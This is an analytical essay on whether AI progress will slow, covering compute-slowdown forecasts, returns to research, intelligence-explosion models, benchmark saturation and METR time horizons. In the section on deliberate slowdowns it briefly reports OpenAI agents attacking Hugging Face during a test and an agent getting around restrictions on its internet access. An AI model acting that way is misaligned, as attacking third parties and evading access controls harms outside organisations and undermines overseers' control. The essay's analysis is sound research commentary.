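*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI agents. In its model, an agent's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as companies use more compute for experiments. If new ideas become harder to find, the compute used for experiments has to keep growing for algorithms to keep improving at the same rate. The main model does not include the number of researchers.

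From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. In the model, this means that the two growth rates must rise and fall together:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If horizons double every seven months and compute starts doubling half as often, horizons will double every 14 months. Going from 20 hours to 160 requires three doublings, so it would take 42 months instead of 21.

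Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used much the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the model is right, every increase in compute by a given factor should lengthen the horizon by the same factor. This relationship fitted the results fairly well, explaining about 91% of the variation within the families. The largest models did somewhat worse than expected, though the gap shrank after Whitfill and colleagues corrected for how developers had divided compute between model size and data. The researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

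They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The model predicts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, whereas the old trend would reach that point in 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

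These dates depend on one company's plans. If OpenAI's revenue stays below its projections, the slowdown could begin before 2028, but faster spending by Anthropic could offset some of the slowdown. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute. Erdil doubts they could do so for long, but if he is wrong, the delays would be much shorter.

### Deliberate slowdowns

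Companies can also slow down by choice. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused training and other work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. By November 17, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included tests of newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but this does not show when OpenAI resumed training or whether it lifted every restriction.

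Pauses this short delay growth by at most a few weeks. A lasting agreement or law could have a much larger effect, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced models. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if governments halved the growth rate of compute, each further doubling of the time horizon would take twice as long.

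## Does AI research get harder, and can AI systems make up the difference?

If compute grows more slowly, AI companies will depend more on better algorithms. How much progress those algorithms can bring depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much of the search AI systems can take over.

### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied this problem across the economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the percentage by which a technology improves in a year, divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If ten researchers once improved a product by 5% a year and the same improvement now takes twenty, research productivity has halved.

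Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the mid-2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 21 times in between, so each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. As with the ten barriers in the earlier example, the pace stayed steady while the effort needed for each step grew.

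There are good reasons to doubt that ideas became 18 times harder to find. Researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. If the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of their number, 18 times as many researchers make discoveries only about four times as fast, and duplication explains much of the fall in productivity. Chip researchers also worked on goals other than density, such as lower power consumption.

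The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. The last doubling added about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first, so measured in transistors added, each researcher became tens of thousands of times more productive. Percentages are probably the better unit for AI, because scaling laws suggest that each further gain requires multiplying effective compute.

Returns to research measure how many times a technology's level doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Chip density doubled 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the returns were about 5.

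### How fast have AI algorithms improved?

For AI, the closest equivalent to chip density is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to reach the same performance. The table shows estimates collected by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A factor of 3 means developers need a third as much compute each year as the year before.

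| What the estimate covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Training image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Running open models on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Pretraining gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 | Not given |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
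| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 | Not given |

These differences compound. In three years, an improvement of 3 times a year makes algorithms 27 times as efficient, and an improvement of 10 times a year makes them 1,000 times as efficient.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Better reinforcement learning, for example, can affect estimates that cover running models or all stages of development, but not those that cover only pretraining. Recent estimates are also uncertain because companies have published little about their training compute since 2024. Tadepalli cites falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed level of performance, but these are a poor substitute because they also reflect cheaper chips and companies' pricing decisions.

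A deeper problem is that some inventions help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* retrained old network designs with and without particular inventions, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only a factor of 2.6 that a developer would get at any scale. Some of the progress that seems to come from better ideas therefore came from using more compute, and would slow if growth in compute slowed.

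Research effort is just as hard to measure. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, and estimates for the leading companies are similar, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year.

In Tadepalli's central figures, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold. If both are right, returns to research are 1.07, and each doubling of efficiency takes nearly twice as many researchers as the last, compared with 15% more for chips. AI research would then be getting harder much faster than chip research did, at almost the rate assumed in the example of the ten barriers.

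This comparison is shaky, though, because most of the efficiency estimates cover years before the hiring boom, and many of the new employees presumably sell or maintain products. With the sector-wide staff figure, the estimated returns rise to about 4.4. If we also count compute for experiments as research effort, they fall to about 0.8. Other published estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models.

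### Why returns of 1 matter

Most models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

yearly improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δ × R^λ / A^β. With β at 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, this rate halves each time the technology becomes four times as good.

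The returns to research are λ/β. As long as people do the research, any β above zero means the number of researchers must keep growing to maintain the same percentage growth. This is true even of chips, whose returns are about 5.

AI changes the calculation because better AI can do more research. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling their efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers those chips can run. R is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β (returns above 1), each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires.

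With λ at 1 and returns of 2, for example, β is 0.5. A doubling of efficiency doubles the research force, which alone would halve the time to the next doubling. But ideas also become harder to find, so the next doubling takes 71% as long as the last. With returns of 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that λ is 1. More crowding would make the pace change more slowly in either direction.

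| Returns to research | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 3 months | 2 weeks | 3.3 years |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 24 months | 57 months | 25 years |

The last row shows that progress could fade even if AI did all AI research. So an intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow once machines could design better machines, though the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. The second row shows that returns slightly above 1 make little difference for years, so it isn't enough to know whether returns are above or below 1.

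The equation also leaves out the time it takes to develop a new AI system and put it to work on the next one, which Ord calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In the first row, the doublings eventually come every few days and then every few hours. To keep up, companies would have to develop new systems that quickly or get several doublings from one generation. When returns are above 1, the equation implies that capabilities approach infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this cannot happen if the generation time cannot shrink towards zero, though progress can still be faster than exponential.

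### Doing more tasks, or doing them more cheaply

The table assumes that enough copies of an AI system can replace any researcher. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, because the same logic implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research output AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of compute fixed.

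Efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks AI can't do limit total output. If AI did half of all tasks at no cost, and research needed every task in fixed proportions, people could concentrate on the other half and at most double total output. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others, which raises the limit to about six times the original output. Under the same assumption, if AI could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

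Greater capability alone is not enough to accelerate progress either, because an AI system that can do more tasks has to spread the same chips over all of them. Better efficiency lets those chips do more work, much as a growing population supplies more researchers. Progress therefore accelerates only if the returns to capability and to efficiency are both above 1, and the smaller of the two determines the long-run pace.

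The returns for efficiency are the 1.07 calculated above. To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, but no public list of those tasks exists. He therefore uses METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days from 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.

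He then looks at how long METR's tasks take people and infers from the longest ones that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs. The 95% range was 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns. In 49% of the simulations, both were above 1, so progress accelerated by itself. In another 37%, only capability returns were above 1.

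He warns that 49% is not the probability of such an acceleration, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The result also depends heavily on how he weights the estimates of algorithmic efficiency. He gives half the weight to the estimate for running open models and a sixth each to those for image classifiers, pretraining, and pretraining gains that do not depend on scale. Dropping the last estimate would raise his central figure for efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26, while relying on it alone would lower that figure to about 0.1.

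The capability returns are further above 1, but the evidence for them is weak for a different reason. The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. Including all tasks that took more than one hour would have lowered the figure to about 30% and the capability returns to about 1.4, which is still enough for an acceleration.

The assumption that a task's length determines its difficulty seems more doubtful. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Choosing which experiment to run next may take a good researcher ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a day of programming.

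If AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as an efficiency gain. It also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it cannot describe fully automated research. The model leaves out the compute that experiments require, though Tadepalli considers experiments potentially one of the biggest bottlenecks.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

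Erdil doubts that software alone could drive a rapid acceleration, mainly because research requires experiments. Without more compute and data, extra artificial researchers would soon run out of ways to test their ideas.

He gives about a 10% chance that, during the decade after April 2025, algorithmic progress will become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He calls his arguments "not very strong" and thinks the chance of such an acceleration is about 50% if they are wrong, which implies a roughly 20% chance that they are wrong.

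OpenAI's use of compute is some evidence that experiments matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 the company used 10% of its research compute for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. A company would be unlikely to use that much compute on experiments if its researchers could work out the answers by thinking harder. But the estimate doesn't show what the company would do if thinking became a hundred times cheaper.

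*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well research labor can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, research needs both inputs in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute. If it is above 1, either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

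The two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58. When they assumed that researchers need experiments as large as the leading models at the time, it was −0.10, which is effectively zero. The second version fits Erdil's claim that many inventions work only at large scale. If that version is right, experiments need more compute as models grow, and more artificial researchers would not help much.

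The chip industry took four decades to expand its research effort 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues reply that 18 times as many artificial researchers could start work within hours or weeks. This difference between AI and human labor could compensate for a large fall in research productivity. But artificial researchers need chips to run on, and experiments need the same chips.

Suppose a company finds the chips to run 18 times as many AI researchers but has no more compute for experiments. If research needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions, progress stays the same. In an intermediate case, each input contributes in proportion to its share of spending. Compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, so the additional researchers would increase research effort about 2.6-fold. That large gain would happen only once, so the company would have to keep finding ways to run more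 researchers to keep progress accelerating.

### What happens after the easy gains?

Eighteen copies of the same AI system may also be less useful than 18 different people, because the copies tend to find the same things. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree.

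Suppose agents can find 40% of all possible improvements to a program, and people have already found half of all the improvements, including half of those agents can find. Agents then quickly find the remaining 20%, which reduces the share nobody has found from 50% to 30%. Adding more agents after that achieves nothing. Further progress has to come from people or from a better model that can find improvements these agents can't.

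In this model, each generation of AI brings a jump in progress followed by a stall. The jumps may be hard to see in practice because companies release models often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve. Progress becomes self-sustaining only if each generation finds gains large enough for the next generation to find even more new ones. That depends on how many fairly simple improvements are left.

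Over about two days in March 2026, an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried roughly 700 changes to a program that trains a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they cut the training time by around 11%. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he said they were not yet groundbreaking research. They included adjusting constants and even changing the random numbers at the start of training.

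Results were similar in a public contest to train a model as good as GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Contestants reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. Muon, a new training method that people developed, reduced it by 21% in one step. Two contributions from AI systems reduced it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Muon came early, when there was more left to improve.

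Cunningham and Shetty estimated in April 2026 that agents could make as much progress on this kind of work as a professional would in a week to a month, and would then run out of improvements to find. A small language model is also unusually easy to improve, since the agent can test a change in about five minutes. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to have more trouble with pretraining large models, where testing a change is expensive.

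Tadepalli points out that their model treats AI labor as unlimited, so it leaves out the cost of running agents. His own model includes that cost but leaves out the possibility, which theirs includes, that a new system quickly exhausts the gains it can find.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives returns to research effort of 1, meaning that efficiency grows in proportion to effort.

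Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 7 points must also triple research productivity, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that research productivity has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents launched. At that rate, 7 points would not quite double it.

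They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback has been getting stronger. This conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the earlier table, the threshold drops to about 7%, which AI has already passed.

The paper could also be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

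An acceleration could also begin and then stop. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total would only halve even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already gets half of a chip's maximum performance can at most become twice as fast.

Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to certain kinds of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will get rapidly better at tasks whose results are easy to check, including improving algorithms and parts of mathematics and programming, but not at the broader skills that most work requires. Faster AI research would then do much less to break barriers such as unreliable judgement on long, messy projects, unless it produced a better way for AI to learn those skills.

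### What AI contributes to research now

AI companies report that their systems do a rapidly growing share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the company is handing more and more of AI development to AI systems, but that they cannot yet design and develop a successor on their own. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent.

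Code is an imperfect measure of research, so Anthropic also divided its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it takes. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, although people still supervised it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and has not published the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the result.

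The effect on the speed of research is much less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that each Anthropic engineer now adds about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times. Yet Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress.

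These figures are compatible because an engineer can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. The 26% figure also suggests only a modest effect, because even if that work no longer took any staff time, the same people could do only about 35% more research, assuming research needs every task in fixed proportions.

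By the same reasoning, the effect would grow quickly as AI took over more of the work. If AI did 90% of it without any help, the same staff could do ten times as much research. A small speed-up in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a large one later, which would depend on whether AI can do the remaining tasks.

On tests of AI research, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program faster or better, but they do poorly at complex debugging. There is less evidence about open-ended research, and Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies with differing results. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's ideas. A high rating doesn't show that an idea would work, so it is weaker evidence of research ability than a successful project would be. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses both in carrying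 out research and in taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing.

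## Do benchmark trends show progress meeting more resistance?

If the remaining barriers were getting harder faster than AI companies could add compute, researchers and AI assistance, new benchmarks should take longer to master than old ones did, and broad indices of AI ability should flatten. If these additions were keeping up with the difficulty, AI systems should master new benchmarks at least as quickly as before, and the indices should keep rising at a steady rate.

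Benchmark scores up to November 2026 fit the second prediction much better. Results from real work are lower, and some have improved far more slowly.

### How quickly new benchmarks fell

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to company figures collected in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models. MATH, a benchmark of high-school problems, had taken more than three years to reach that point.

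Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's test puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

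Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts from over 100 fields, has remained challenging for longer. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score was about 5% in early 2025 and 25% that October. Astra scored 57.2% eleven months later, though it could use software tools, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

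| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | Epoch AI corrected the problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Another software setup gave 99.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5%, early 2025 | 57.2%, September 2026 | Later score allowed tools |

Some recent tests still leave plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But none of the three benchmarks in the table shows the slow start and long wait we would expect if research had stalled.

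The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by estimating a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so it can use harder tests to track progress when easier ones saturate. The best model's score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score grew by roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and roughly 15 points a year after.

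Since then, the index has risen at a nearly constant rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives Epoch AI's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, measured 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference is too small to prove another acceleration, but neither figure looks like a slowdown.

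### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizons are easier to interpret than index points. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have even odds on every task.

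The table shows the horizons METR measured on the January 2026 version of its test suite, with the uncertainty range for each.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
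| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR (2026) calculated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this apparent acceleration depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous task suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131. METR then added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. These changes lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

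The suite was also running out of tasks that the best models failed. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for that agent. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those under timed conditions, so METR estimated the lengths of the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

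The range for Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, it was no better than Opus 4.5, while at the high end, the horizon had grown twelvefold in under three months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that even the ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. So METR's chart is good evidence about progress over several years but poor evidence about any particular few months.

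On November 20, METR published results from a larger suite, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote that the models were also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

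A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's earlier figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. This is no evidence that progress had slowed or sped up, given how much those figures moved when METR changed the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered a range of 15 to 40 hours likely for the end of the year, and a work week is already at the top of that range.

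### Why gains shrink near 100%

Gains in a percentage score must eventually shrink, because a model that already answers 90% of the questions correctly can gain at most 10 points. El Louadi (2025) overlooks this limit in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He reports that the yearly gain on the MMLU exam questions fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He takes this as evidence of diminishing returns and uses it to argue against the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster.

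Suppose the best score rose from 44% to about 60% in one year, and from 88% to 91.6% in a later year. The first gain removed 29% of the remaining errors and the second removed 30%. By that measure the second gain was slightly larger, although it was less than a quarter as large in percentage points.

Results on other tests that year also contradict El Louadi's reading. In 2025, MMLU scores rose by 3.6 points, while the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 20. The same spending by the same companies produced both gains, but MMLU scores were already near the maximum, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam had started near zero. Dividing all spending on AI research by the gain on one set of exam questions also makes little sense, since hardly any of that money was meant to raise MMLU scores.

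The same thing is now happening in research mathematics, where AI systems have less than three points left to gain on FrontierMath Tier 4 but continue to solve harder problems. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, on which an Anthropic model had made a partial advance in August. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean code to 76,000. If the proof is right, it is one of the largest advances in the history of mathematics, and a saturated benchmark could not have measured it.

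### How else can a benchmark mislead?

Benchmark designers usually choose tasks just beyond the best current models, because a test that all models pass or all models fail is useless for comparing them. How long a benchmark lasts before models master it therefore depends partly on how hard its designers made it. If ARC-AGI-3 had been made much harder, it would have lasted longer, but that wouldn't mean research had slowed.

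Benchmark lifetimes have been short even though designers have mostly chosen harder targets. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, observes that older benchmarks compared specialized AI systems with ordinary people, whereas prominent newer ones compare general-purpose systems with experts. He thinks the rapid turnover is unlikely to be purely a measurement artifact, because practical and commercial uses of AI were also growing quickly. But designers still prefer tasks that a computer can score, which are also the tasks that reinforcement learning handles best. AI systems can therefore master one benchmark after another without making much progress on work that is hard to score.

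Faulty benchmark questions usually make progress seem to stop earlier than it does, which may have happened on SWE-bench Verified. Training on the test makes progress look greater than it is, and OpenAI's audit of that benchmark found that leading models had already seen some of its problems. Mowshowitz notes that Epoch AI's recent reviews found severe issues in several other common benchmarks.

FrontierMath had errors too, and in June 2026 Epoch AI published a version that corrected 42% of all its problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from slightly different tests, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if errors had hidden correct answers to 42% of the Tier 4 problems, fixing them would account for less than half of the 93-point gain.

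Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. That 37-point difference is larger than Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 on the standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers complained that rival developers cannot use the harness that preserves reasoning.

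The lower number is better for comparing companies, and the higher one is closer to what Astra can do with its full working notes. But putting the July score and the 99.9% on the same chart would greatly exaggerate the pace of progress.

Comparisons can be uneven for reasons other than the harness. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, scored 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

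A chart of the best score on each benchmark can also combine the strengths of several systems. AGI Society makes this point about the announced Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI attributed to an internal model more capable than Astra. A company that buys access to one model therefore may not get all the capabilities the chart shows.

### What happens on real work?

In 2026 OpenAI and Google began to publish how often their AI agents succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from these data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools. Benchmark-based estimates of this 80% task length are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure, or roughly six to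 nine hours.

Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's specialists are skilled but new to each task, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code. Naam cites an estimate that an insider could be up to ten times faster, which could account for most of the difference but would still leave a factor of three or four.

METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks, since code can pass every test and still be too badly organized to use.

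Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If it rose just as fast, its lower level would matter little, since a fortyfold gap is only about five doublings.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If we fit a curve like METR's to each month's two rates, the 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

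On this reading, agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks but barely more reliable on short ones. That would differ from METR's data, in which the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But a curve fitted to two points is weak evidence, especially when it is used to estimate an 80% horizon from success rates below 50%. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the success rates understate progress.

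Agents' success depended as much on the type of work as on its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

Tests of judgement gave some of the weakest results. In METR's new suite, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. These are first measurements, so we don't yet know how quickly the scores will rise.

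Epoch AI had a similar result when it gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. Because this standard is pass or fail, models could improve considerably without meeting it. Human grading does not always produce slow trends, as the Remote Labor Index shows.

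OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer programs. The best system at the end of 2025 happened to get the same score on an earlier benchmark of simple computer use. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so systems may have improved in between even though the scores match. If designers keep replacing the tasks, the failure rate can stay at about a quarter for a long time.

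In software production, too, activity has grown more than results. In 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Deciding what to build, testing it and finding users still limit how much software reaches people. Some of these limits are barriers AI has yet to overcome, but others, such as the number of hours people spend using software, would remain even if AI could program perfectly.

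### Marcus's objection

After Astra's launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither named a test that would settle the matter. Gary Marcus responded by pointing to ten very different tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. They would count a single system's success on at least eight of the ten as strong evidence that it was general, so a high score on one benchmark would not be enough.

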